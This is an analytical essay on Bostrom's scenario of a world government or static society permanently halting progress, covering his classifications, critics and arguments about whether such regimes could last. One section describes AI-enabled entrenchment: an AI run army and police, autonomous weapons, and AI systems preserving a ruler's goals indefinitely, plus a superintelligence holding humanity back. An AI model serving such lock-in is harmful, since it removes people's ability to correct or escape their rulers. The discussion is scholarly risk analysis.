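# Bostrom's “crunch” by world government or static society: a permanent halt to progress

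## Bostrom's scenario and its premises

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) and catalogued the forms such a risk could take. Many of his scenarios end in extinction, but in this one people go on living, perhaps quite comfortably, under a world government or some other fixed social order that has permanently stopped technological progress. Bostrom gave the scenario two short paragraphs and thought it fairly unlikely, though later authors built a good deal more on the idea.

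### The 2002 classification

Bostrom classifies risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. He defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Bostrom points out that trial and error is useless against such a risk because there is no second attempt.

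Bostrom's "terminal" category includes more than death. For an individual, he counts a lifetime prison sentence as well as a fatal accident, and for a people, permanent enslavement as well as genocide. He classes a stifling religious or cultural era as endurable, even if it is global, provided that it passes. He also classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, though he calls it extremely horrible.

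He then divided existential risks into four classes, taking the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
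- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished.

Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives, which people might one day become. A crunch differs from a shriek in that no one becomes posthuman. A bad regime can be part of either, and the paper separately lists, among the shrieks, a repressive world government that rules over a posthuman world.

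### A lid on progress

Bostrom lists this scenario among the crunches, under the heading "Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress." He writes that one could imagine a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement coming to dominate the world. If its government could by then be secured against insurrection, through advanced surveillance or mind control, it "might permanently put a lid on humanity's potential" to reach a posthuman level. Bostrom hedges each of these steps and offers no further argument.

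The world government in the crunch is "misguided" in that the people in charge hold a mistaken view of progress, and nobody can remove them. Bostrom does not object to world government as such. In an appendix to the same paper, he argues that a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, may be the only way to avoid one kind of whimper, and he says that a democratic world government could be a singleton.

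His one example is Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*. He does not explain the choice in 2002, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the novel's world as a static caste society under ten world controllers, who keep the population placid with psychological conditioning, biotechnology and the drug soma. They also hold back scientific exploration for fear of upsetting the social equilibrium.

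In the sixteenth chapter of Huxley's novel, Mustapha Mond, the controller for Western Europe, explains to a visitor how the controllers hold back progress. The Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, which the controllers leave unused. They could synthesize all their food, but they keep a third of the population on the land. Researchers may work on little besides the most immediate problems. Mond, a former physicist, compares what remains of science to a cookery book that nobody may add to without the head cook's permission. The controllers send people who persist in thinking for themselves to live on islands. Controls on science began after a Nine Years' War, when a frightened public would accept "anything for a quiet life," and Mond calls the result "the stablest equilibrium in history."

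The society in *Brave New World* is a crunch because nobody in it is posthuman. The controllers rely so heavily on biotechnology that a reader could take the novel for a story about posthumanity gone wrong, which would make it a shriek. Bostrom (2005) rejects that reading in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. The citizens live about as long as we do, and their intellectual and emotional faculties are stunted because the controllers use technology to cripple them on purpose.

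The novel fits Bostrom's description less well in another respect, because Mond is not a fundamentalist. The state religion is a tool of indoctrination, there is no ecological cause, and he defends the arrangement by saying that it keeps people happy and safe. If this is a fair example, the rulers who might stop progress include well-meaning people outside the two movements Bostrom names.

A novel is very weak evidence that such a thing could happen. Elsewhere in the 2002 paper, Bostrom warns of a "good-story bias", in which people overrate scenarios that make for good fiction because fiction has made them familiar. He was thinking of films in which heroes fight off monsters and robots, but the warning applies to Huxley's novel too.

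Bostrom's other paragraph describes a static social equilibrium, a social order that sustains itself and blocks progress with or without a world government. In support, he observes that many regions today have great difficulty building institutions that can support high growth, and that in many places in the past, progress stood still or went backwards for significant periods. He concludes only that economic and technological progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us."

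The observations support that conclusion, but they fall well short of a permanent, worldwide halt. Regions with weak institutions exist alongside growing regions, and the historical standstills were also local. Bostrom gives no example of a static order that covered the world, and he does not describe what, other than a government, would keep one in place.

### How likely he thought it

Bostrom's other crunches are resource depletion or environmental ruin, "dysgenic" selection against intellectual talent, a technological arrest in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult, and a catch-all for anything unforeseen. Under the catch-all, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence, an artificial mind far beyond human ability, that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this could count as a "whimper" (apparently a slip for "crunch"), because the machine would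 have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity. Otherwise, the outcome would be a shriek.

Bostrom tried to order the risks within each class roughly by probability, more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. A halt to progress under a world government or static society comes second of the five crunches, behind resource depletion. But he thought crunches much less probable than bangs, and advised readers to keep them in mind without letting them dominate their thinking. He added that crunches would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

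Bostrom wrote in the paper that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. That figure covers all four classes of disaster together, and he later described it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as having "no time limit." He gave no separate figure for crunches or for this scenario.

### Five premises

Bostrom sketches an outcome and does not lay out an argument for it. Written as an argument, the scenario needs five premises:

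1. A social order that opposes technological development, or cannot sustain it, comes to prevail everywhere.
2. That order blocks development before humanity reaches posthumanity.
3. It can defeat whatever opposition arises.
4. The block never ends.
5. What humanity loses as a result is most of its potential.

All five premises have to hold. If the order leaves one capable country outside, that country can continue to progress. If the block on progress lasts a thousand years and then lifts, the result is a very long dark age, which Bostrom counts as endurable.

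Bostrom gives the most support to the premise that a social order can block development. The struggling regions and the historical standstills are both evidence for it, though only at a local scale. Later in the paper, he seems to weaken this premise by saying that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in today's world, with its many autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance. A world government backed by surveillance would remove those conditions, so that version of the scenario survives. The version without a world government is harder to defend, because it may leave many autonomous powers in place, and by Bostrom's own reasoning at least one of them would be likely to develop the technology.

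Bostrom only asserts that such an order could come to prevail everywhere, and offers no support beyond "one could imagine." He does not say how a religious or ecological movement would win over, or conquer, the countries that did not share its views. Where he discusses international action, he calls a broad consensus among nation states difficult and in many instances impossible. Huxley at least supplies a cause, a terrible war.

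Bostrom names surveillance and mind control as means of defeating opposition, and makes the scenario conditional on their existing by the time the movement takes power. This suggests how opposition might be defeated, but it is not evidence that these means would be enough.

Bostrom gives less support for the claim that the halt would be permanent. He uses the word "permanently" in the sentence about putting a lid on humanity's potential, but doesn't argue for it. Security against insurrection rules out one way a regime might end, and he does not discuss others, such as rulers changing their minds.

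Bostrom's definitions imply that a crunch would lose most of humanity's potential. He defines a crunch as a failure to reach posthumanity, and he assumes that most of what humanity could achieve requires reaching it. He acknowledges that, because of how he defines existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster. He gives no argument here that would persuade someone who doubts that posthumanity is worth reaching.

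Bostrom later raised several of these weak points himself. In *The Future of Humanity* he asks whether humanity might "decide" to stop developing technology at some level, either by design or as a side effect of its institutions. An account of such a decision, he writes, would have to explain where enough unwillingness would come from to overcome innovation, which currently looks inexorable. It would also have to explain how the decision would take hold globally, so that no country or underground movement could continue the research, and how the policy would avoid being overturned over tens of thousands of years and beyond. He does not answer these questions, and he concludes that a plateau is relatively unlikely.

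Bostrom also raises the possibility that the methods used to enforce a halt could themselves make humanity posthuman. If a regime used mind control on everyone, or constant surveillance to steer the whole species along a set path, it might change the human condition so deeply that the result would count as posthuman. Humanity would then have passed the point where it was supposed to stop, and the outcome would no longer be a crunch.

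The strength of this objection depends on what "posthuman" means. In 2002 Bostrom used the word for a society of highly enhanced beings. By 2009 he was using it for any radical change in the human condition, with or without changes to human nature. Ordinary people under perfect surveillance are not enhanced, and Huxley's citizens are, if anything, diminished. The objection is therefore strong under the later definition but fairly weak under the earlier one, for which the scenario was written.

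### The 2013 restatement

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced his earlier categories of existential risk, such as bangs and crunches, with a new classification. It is based on technological maturity, which a civilization reaches when its economic productivity and control over nature are near the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run whole-brain emulations or entirely artificial superintelligent minds.

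There are again four classes of existential risk. Humanity may go extinct before it reaches technological maturity. It may survive but never reach maturity, which is permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a way that is badly and permanently flawed, or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

A world where progress has permanently halted now belongs in the category of permanent stagnation, whose criteria are purely descriptive. An observer with enough information could tell whether a civilization had stagnated without deciding what a good future would be, whereas calling a mature civilization "flawed" requires a value judgment.

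A civilization counts as mature if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the relevant technologies should it decide to, even if it never does. A civilization whose rulers merely refused to use available capabilities would therefore be mature, and presumably flawed. Mond's shelved inventions suggest that Huxley's regime fits this description, but his government also suppresses the pure science that maturity would require, so stagnation seems the better label.

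Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of permanent stagnation:

- In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it.
- In plateauing, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity.
- In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers in a cycle that goes on until humanity dies out.

Bostrom mentions, without much enthusiasm, a stable world government that forbids progress as a case of plateauing. He says that rapid social and technological change makes a plateau look less imminent, but that "scenarios could be concocted" in which a stable global regime blocks further technological change. He doesn't say here who would run the regime or why they would want to stop progress, and he no longer mentions the religious and ecological movements he included in 2002.

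In a 2013 note, Bostrom still discusses the means of control. He writes that improved techniques of governance, such as ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation, might secure the regime's hold on power so firmly that its overthrow becomes impossible. This is a stronger claim than the one he made about insurrections in 2002, though it keeps the "might," and it concerns only how a regime that already ruled the world could stay in power. As in 2002, he leaves open how the regime would come to rule the world.

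## What counts as a permanent halt, and whether it would be a catastrophe

The religious or ecological world government in Bostrom's sketch stops technology, suppresses opposition and never ends. These are separate conditions, and a society can have one without the others. A halt limits what a society can do, oppression concerns how rulers treat people, and lock-in concerns whether later generations can change what they inherit. Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, was brutally oppressive, but it industrialized quickly and did not last.

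Bostrom lists a repressive regime among the shrieks. In this scenario, an intolerant government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, becomes stable and chooses to realize only a very small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. A small group could set up such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. These rulers might share the beliefs of the fundamentalists in the crunch, but unlike them, they have posthuman technology and waste most of its benefit.

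Stable totalitarianism could be either a crunch or a shriek. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a global totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. That description doesn't specify whether technology keeps advancing. A crunch also need not be totalitarian, since Bostrom's static social equilibrium doesn't require a government.

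In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats lock-in as the common feature of all existential catastrophes. He writes that to lose our potential is to get "locked into a bad set of futures". Those futures might contain no humans, no civilization, or a civilization stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value", which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. A permanent halt in which civilization survived would have to fall into this last category.

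### Who wants the dystopia

Ord sorts dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest. In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, he gives the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as examples, though he doubts that either had the aims or the means to establish lasting rule over the whole world. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he spoke of "a world in chains" whose people live extremely constrained lives.

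An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but nobody can escape alone. The entry on dystopias at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it survives because no one dares to be the first to stop.

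A desired dystopia is one that most people living in it want, although it has gone wrong in a way they do not recognize. In the entry's example, which comes from Bostrom, people hand over more and more of life to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, until an advanced and busy civilization contains nobody who could benefit from it.

These types do not correspond neatly to Bostrom's categories. His fundamentalist government would be an enforced dystopia, whereas *Brave New World* is mostly a desired one, since conditioning makes the citizens like their lives. Bostrom did not explain how a static order could hold without a government, but Alexander's example suggests one way. People might all prefer progress and still punish anyone who attempted it. This is only a toy example, however, and does not show that a real society could get stuck this way permanently.

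Ord's phrase "little or no value" is a poor description of a comfortable static world. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilization without most of the value it could have had, and how much of that value is missing depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, a world where everyone lived forever at the standard of the most privileged people in today's richest countries could be a dystopia because so much more happiness was possible, though few people would use the word that way in conversation.

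### Five test cases

Suppose that a free and contented world votes to stop developing technology at about its present level, and that every later generation agrees. Nobody is oppressed, but this is permanent stagnation as Bostrom defined it in 2013. It is less clear whether it meets his general definition of existential risk, which he words in one place as the "destruction" of humanity's potential and in another as a "failure" to realize it. The case fits only the second wording, because voters could still change their minds at the next election.

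In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) makes a similar point about space. Never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet is a non-event, and so perhaps not a catastrophe, but an event that made settlement much less likely could still be one. By this reasoning, the vote is a catastrophe only if it binds people later on. A ban that future majorities could not repeal would qualify, but it would also make the world less free than it was on the day of the vote.

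A tyranny that keeps innovating is easier to classify. If its science makes anyone posthuman, it is a shriek. In the 2013 scheme it would be a "flawed realization", a label Bostrom uses only when no one can feasibly correct the flaw and only a small part of the possible value is realized. A tyranny that later reforms therefore does not qualify, however vile it was.

If a regime has sufficiently powerful superintelligence but forbids its wider use, the outcome is not stagnation, though it may be a flawed realization. Technological maturity depends on what a civilization could quickly develop if it decided to, and Bostrom adds that a civilization of sufficiently powerful superintelligent machines would already qualify. The regime's subjects could still have the same medicines and tools for centuries, which to them could look just like a halt.

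The verdict changes if the system is too weak to supply the other technologies quickly, and it may change if the rulers have restricted the system so thoroughly that even they could not release it. Bostrom's wording is unclear for this case because it refers to a civilization's decisions, and here only a handful of people can decide.

The label matters because it implies a value judgment. Bostrom expects general agreement in condemning a future where a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities unused. A government that used superintelligence to cure disease and keep the peace, while banning private use, would be much harder to condemn, because someone would have to show that it wasted most of what was possible.

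Bostrom's writing suggests that a halt that ends after 10,000 years would be endurable. In 2002 he counted transitory dark ages as endurable, and in 2013 he called a delay of even several million years "brief". A civilization that starts from one planet and cannot travel faster than light would take billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually obtain, so a late start would make little difference.

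A permanent halt would be a great loss to the people alive at the time. Bostrom acknowledges in the 2002 paper that a desirable future might have to include as many people now living as possible. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would die first unless life extension or cryonics saved them. He does not resolve this problem.

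Ord cares more about the state in which a halt leaves humanity. In another passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that an existential catastrophe need not be inescapable or last millions of years, but it must close off almost all of our potential, so that when the regime ends, humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover. If all our chances survive the 10,000 years, he calls the period a dark age. If the static society has burned the fuels needed for a restart, the halt could be an existential catastrophe even though it ended.

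No one living at the start of a halt would know how long it was going to last. Greaves allows for this by defining an existential catastrophe through expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Simplified, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × [V − V(X)]

where V is the expected value of humanity's future beforehand, V(C) is its expected value if C happens, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The fraction α is deliberately vague, and Greaves considers both 90 and 50 percent reasonable. One of her examples is a global dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. Its arrival is a catastrophe even if the unlikely overthrow later happens. A halt that was almost certain to be permanent when it began would be one too, even if luck ended it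 after 10,000 years.

The last case assumes a permanent ban on one technology while others advance. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on the technology. The world could ban ozone-destroying chemicals forever and lose very little. But Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformative change to human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", presumably even if rockets and computers kept improving. Superintelligence is a harder case, because a civilization that knew how to build it and refrained could be mature, while one that never learned how probably could not.

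### How much a halt would lose

Bostrom argues that existential catastrophes are so bad mainly because of how many future lives are at stake. He assumes, for simplicity, that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it does not depend on when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. If Earth could sustain a billion people for another billion years, that would allow 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

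Bostrom applies the figure of 10¹⁶ lives to existential catastrophes in general, but it measures the lives that extinction would prevent. A static society could keep a billion people on Earth for a billion years and include all of those lives. If humanity could never have left Earth, the only loss from a halt would be the improvements those people missed. Bostrom thinks these could be considerable, since disease, poverty and injustice mar so many lives today. With α at one half, though, the halt would be a catastrophe on Greaves's definition only if it cut the expected value of the future by more than half, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it would.

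A permanent halt would lose far more if humanity could otherwise settle space. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, assuming among other things that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Software minds would raise the figure to 10⁵⁴ subjective years. A society confined to Earth would get 10¹⁸ years, or one part in 10¹⁶ of the smaller total. Even if the chance of ever settling space were one in a million, a permanent halt would lose nearly all of the expected value.

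The case for calling a comfortable halt a catastrophe of this size therefore depends on space settlement or software minds, and on counting it as a loss that some people would never exist because of the halt. Greaves notes that some approaches to ethics give special weight to effects on particular people, and that it is unclear what these approaches imply even about extinction. If failing to create someone harms no one, then leaving planets empty does not harm the people who might have lived there.

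Bostrom also objects that standing still may not be safe. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. The rocket could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. A society that never left Earth would end, at the latest, when the brightening sun made the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now.

### Keeping options open

Bostrom also has an argument that does not require a settled theory of value. He writes that we may be badly confused about what is worth wanting, so we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He hopes for a future humanity with better judgment, more capacity to coordinate, much greater technological powers and uncorrupted values. A permanent halt would rule out those technological powers, and if it resembled Huxley's controls on science, it would probably rule out the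 better judgment too.

I find this more persuasive than the argument from scale, but it counts against lock-in more than against stopping.

A society that paused for a thousand years could keep the option of developing further, and it might use the time to think. Bostrom allows that the shortest path may not be the best, since a civilization that gains certain powers before it has enough insight and coordination may be doomed. Development can also close off options, because dangerous technologies are hard to uninvent.

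People can care about the future without being utilitarians. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who asks for loyalty to humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, a more just society, artistic traditions and the lives of our grandchildren. A static society could preserve our grandchildren's lives and many of the traditions but give up much of the search for knowledge. On Adams's view, that would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than extinction.

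### Whose ideal

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that Bostrom's definitions build in a transhumanist ideal, that the best future has maximum technology and enhanced, posthuman lives. They point out that a nuclear war that soon killed everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would both count as existential catastrophes. They expect many people to find it strange to treat these as morally equivalent. Bostrom does describe stagnation as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, though his definitions alone do not make the two outcomes equivalent.

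Cremer and Kemp have thin evidence that few people share the transhumanist ideal. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male, but this describes the association's members and not what everyone else thinks. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked, and that an unpopular view may be correct. They object to a small group settling the matter for everyone while moral uncertainty remains.

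Cremer and Kemp think Ord's more neutral word, "potential", only hides the problem. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. They reply that we cannot identify threats to our potential without already having some idea of what it is, and that someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality may see nothing abhorrent in a future without industry. They recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society, perhaps starting with dystopias that are unacceptable under most theories of value. Those would probably include a permanent tyranny but not the contented world that voted to stop.

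Bostrom concedes part of this. He writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A halt that saved humanity from extinction might be an example. If humanity can never leave Earth, further development would double the value of each life, and a halt would remove the danger of extinction, then the halt is the better choice whenever the chance of surviving further development is below one half. If development could instead lead to 10³⁴ years of life in space, with each year worth the same, that chance would have to be below one in 10¹⁶.

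## Whether a regime or a static society could last

Bostrom never explained how a static world order could last permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan supplied much of an explanation in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) while working on a different question, whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to fall or were just unlucky.

### Rivals and successors

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted, since he faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their successors then softened the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng in effect privatized Chinese agriculture, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Caplan thinks these leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives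 and wealth, and he rejects the common view that their systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

They lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this first-hand. If a regime cuts off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, its future leaders will probably be more loyal for a few generations. But it will also stop learning from other countries, and may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

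Caplan argues that the officials of a totalitarian world government would have no better-run country to compare with their own, and that it "could economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind." Stagnation could even make such a government more secure, he adds, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid any change that threatens the regime." Rulers might therefore stop progress just to stay in power, even if they lacked the strong beliefs that lead Bostrom's rulers to stop it.

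The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that nobody could emigrate from a world state. People have always escaped bad governments by leaving, and the risk of losing workers and businesses gives governments some reason to treat them well. A world state would remove both the escape and the incentive. It is less clear how this would affect how long the state lasted, since emigration can also prolong a regime by removing its most determined critics.

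The historical evidence for this is thin. Caplan acknowledges that there have been few totalitarian regimes, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc is in effect one observation. His argument also covers only one cause of reform, which is officials seeing freer countries. Officials who had never seen one could still want reform because they had read about the past or disliked killing people.

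He notes that authoritarian regimes, which demand less of their subjects, have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. Many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so a glimpse of life abroad does little to threaten them. If the same holds for a world government, the most durable kind might be fairly mild, closer to the one in Huxley's novel than the one in Orwell's.

### What AI could change

In 2002 Bostrom imagined that surveillance would protect a regime from insurrection. Caplan thinks better surveillance would add little, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He considers secret sceptics inside the ruling party a greater threat. A regime might use brain scans to find them, genetic tests to keep them out, or drugs to make everyone more docile. Life extension would be simpler still, because the regime would not need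 to replace a ruler who never died.

The 80,000 Hours profile asks what advanced AI would add, and goes through three forces that have brought totalitarian regimes down:

- External rivals: a state with far better AI than anyone else could conquer other states or threaten them into obedience, and then watch for anyone who was catching up.
- Internal resistance: surveillance and lie detection could expose a movement before it became dangerous, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, who have occasionally refused to carry out tyrannical orders.
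- Succession: a ruler could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same aims after the ruler's death.

Much depends on whether one state could keep a technological lead. Caplan considers this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread a breakthrough before its discoverer could use it to rearrange world politics. 80,000 Hours takes the possibility more seriously, since a sufficiently powerful system might let its owner stop anyone else from building one. The profile also says that new technology could help a regime's opponents, for example by making it easier for a resistance movement to share information.

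AI would make the biggest difference to succession. A human heir has to be persuaded of the founder's beliefs and may only pretend to hold them, whereas a computer can copy a stored set of instructions exactly. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could keep many copies of the ruling AI system, repair corrupted ones with error-correcting software, and have the system move to new hardware as the old wore out.

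Writers had claimed for some time, without much detailed argument, that AI could make a society stable for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls its own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would make it technically feasible for people to preserve a detailed specification of their goals far into the future without losing any of it. They argue that it would also be technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

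The conclusion depends on someone building the AI and making it reliably pursue the chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The institution also needs enough power to defend itself, and the report considers a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. The report therefore gives strong reasons to think a dominant order could last, but much weaker reasons to think a hostile one would become dominant. A regime run by such capable machines might also not count as a crunch, for the reasons given in the previous section.

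### What could end it

In 2013, Bostrom raised a general objection to the idea that a plateau could be permanent. Humanity's technology lies between the minimum needed for survival and full maturity, and it is less likely to stay in that range over longer periods. Eventually, humanity would probably either resume its progress or collapse, perhaps to extinction.

This is a good reason to doubt that a comfortable static world would last a billion years. It is only partly reassuring, though, because a permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe, and a worse one than permanent stasis.

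Caplan gives a reason to fear that such a regime would collapse, which is that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government with the same habits might miss the early signs of a pandemic or a famine. If it had also frozen its science, it would have only old technology to respond with, and no other country could help. On the other hand, these regimes can act very effectively on a threat they take seriously, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons with remarkable speed.

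Progress could resume if the rulers' values changed. An evolutionary psychologist argues that they almost certainly would change, in an EA Forum post titled *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* Dictators cannot control which traits their descendants inherit, and family dynasties usually go wrong within a few generations. Their subjects will evolve as well, and over thousands of generations selection will favour whatever helps them evade control. According to the post, putting an AI in charge would not make the regime permanent. An AI with fixed values would be "static and brittle", and its subjects would eventually find a way around it. An AI that could adapt might end up with different values, in which case the original regime would not have lasted.

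Commenters replied that a regime could take over human reproduction, and that an AI might adapt far too quickly for human evolution to matter. One pointed out that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years.

The psychologist's dilemma also assumes that a system cannot change its methods without changing its aims. A general can abandon a plan without changing sides, and an AI might learn new tactics for enforcing the same ban. No one knows whether it could do this for thousands of years.

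Factions could end a halt to progress much sooner than evolution could. Several leading Communists competed to succeed Stalin, and the winner, Khrushchev, later let Stalin's victims publish their writings. A world government run by people would have similar contests, and a candidate could seek support by promising to relax the rules. One such winner would be enough to restart progress, so a permanent halt would require its supporters to win every contest.

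### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If a static order has a constant 1 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have even odds of lasting that long, its constant yearly chance of ending would have to be about 1 in 1,400. For even odds of lasting a million years, it would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Somin uses the same kind of arithmetic to warn against world government. If a democratic world state had a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, he writes, the risk over a century would be 37 percent. But 37 percent is the chance that democracy would survive, and the risk is 63 percent. The correction helps his case, but the arithmetic applies to dictatorships too. If the new dictatorship also had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it would probably be gone within a century. He has to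 assume that a world state would become a dictatorship much more easily than it would stop being one. The absence of rivals is a reason to believe this, but we can't infer from it how large the difference would be.

It is unrealistic to assume a constant yearly chance of collapse, partly because whatever protects a regime one year may also protect it the next. Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that any world regime would face a yearly risk of 1 percent, and a 10 percent probability that the technology of control works so well that the risk is only 0.001 percent. The average yearly risk is then about 0.9 percent. If that average applied every year, the regime would have about 1 chance in 8,400 of lasting 1,000 years. The true chance is about 1 in 10, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which control works, about which twentieth-century regimes provide little evidence.

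The yearly risk of the order ending might also fall as rulers eliminated their opponents. If it began at 1 percent and halved every century, about 13 percent of such orders would never end. But the risk would have to keep falling towards zero forever. If volcanic eruptions, asteroids or anything else beyond the rulers' control kept it above some fixed level, however low, the order would certainly end eventually.

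### A static society without a world government

Bostrom thought that a static social equilibrium might stop progress even without a world government. The closest example in Caplan's chapter is the world of Orwell's *1984*, divided among three totalitarian states. All three are miserable, so their officials see nothing better abroad, and each state only has to keep up with two others that are barely advancing. Orwell adds that constant war keeps each population loyal. Caplan thinks such a world could last, but that it would be in danger if the states broke up, because each additional country might liberalize and make the rest look bad.

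A halt to progress is much less likely to last if many countries have to maintain it. If each country had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of abandoning the halt, a single world state would have a 37 percent chance of maintaining it for 1,000 years, and three states would have a 5 percent chance of all doing so. With 190 countries, the first would abandon it after about five years on average.

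A static society is even harder to sustain than that suggests, because a country gains by innovating while everyone else stands still. It can become richer than its neighbours and eventually conquer them. For the static society to last, something has to outweigh this incentive everywhere. A shared belief so strong that nobody wants new technology could do so, but it would have to survive in every country at once. Punishment by the neighbours could also work, as in Alexander's story of the electric shocks, but they would need to notice the innovation early and be strong enough to stop it. If they organized themselves to do this reliably, they would have created something close to a world government.

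Tokugawa Japan is a historical example of a regime that tried to limit change. The shoguns ruled from 1603 to 1868 over some 260 domains, whose lords largely ran their own affairs and could have gained by getting ahead of one another. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and lords to build large ships, and it soon limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Lords had to spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. The arrangement lasted over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far Japan had fallen behind in weaponry. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had acquired Western arms, then led the overthrow of the shogunate.

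This is very close to what Caplan predicts for a state that shuts itself off, although Tokugawa Japan was not totalitarian. The Japanese case gives less support to the idea of a static society without a government, because the shogunate did much to restrain the domains.

It is also doubtful that Japan was static while the shoguns kept it isolated. In *Economic and Demographic Change in Preindustrial Japan* (1977), Susan Hanley and Kozo Yamamura argued that the economy grew and living standards rose during the period. Japanese scholars studied European medicine and astronomy from Dutch books, especially after the shogunate relaxed its restrictions on foreign books in 1720.

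### What the estimates measure

A few people have put numbers on related outcomes:

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Somin | Global totalitarianism within a century or two, if a world government is established | "far less than 50 percent" |
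| 80,000 Hours | Someone uses technology to entrench their rule indefinitely, over roughly the next century | about 0.3% |

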